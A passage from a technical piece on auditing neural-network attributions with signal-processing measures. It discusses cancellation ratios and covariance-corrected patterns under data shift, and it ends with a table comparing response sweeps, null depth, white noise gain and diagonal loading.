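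Anyone can lower the cancellation ratio by merging parts, so no fixed threshold works for all models. Auditors can still compare ratios if they keep the division into parts and the baseline constant, for example between two versions of a model or between ordinary and disputed decisions.

The last objection is that patterns need representative data. Suppose an auditor computes the pattern for the weights (1, −0.990) after the interference has shifted from (1, 1) to (1, 1.2). The covariances with the output are now (−16.8, −23.6) instead of (2.99, 0), so the pattern mostly reflects leaked interference. It misdescribes the signal, but it correctly shows that the model no longer removes the interference. Recomputing the pattern on fresh data could therefore alert the auditor to the shift, whereas inspecting the weights could not, because they have not changed. PatternLocal needs data that are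 not only representative but also close to each input.

| Measure | How to compute it on a network | What it adds to attribution scores | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response sweep | Add test patterns to inputs and record the change in output | Which disturbances the output ignores | Speech networks, including the missing null found by Cohen and colleagues | Covers only the chosen patterns and starting inputs |
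| Null depth | Compare the responses to a wanted and an unwanted pattern | How completely the model removes a disturbance | Speech networks, with nulls of about 25 to over 40 dB | Random patterns can look like nulls; real nulls can be narrow |
| White noise gain | Divide the squared response to the signal by the squared length of the gradient | The smallest change that can imitate the signal | Sensor arrays; none found for attribution | Depends on the units of the inputs |
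| Cancellation ratio | Divide the sum of absolute contributions by the absolute net | How far the scores offset each other | Image classifiers and language models | Depends on the baseline and the list of parts |
| Covariance-corrected pattern | Compute the covariance of the inputs with a linear output | Where the extracted signal appears | Brain-signal decoders, such as that of Semenkov and colleagues | Unsuitable or outdated data |
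| Diagonal loading | Refit the weights with a growing penalty on their length | Whether the model needs its cancellation | Array theory and the two-sensor calculation | Can make scores tidy by making the model worse |
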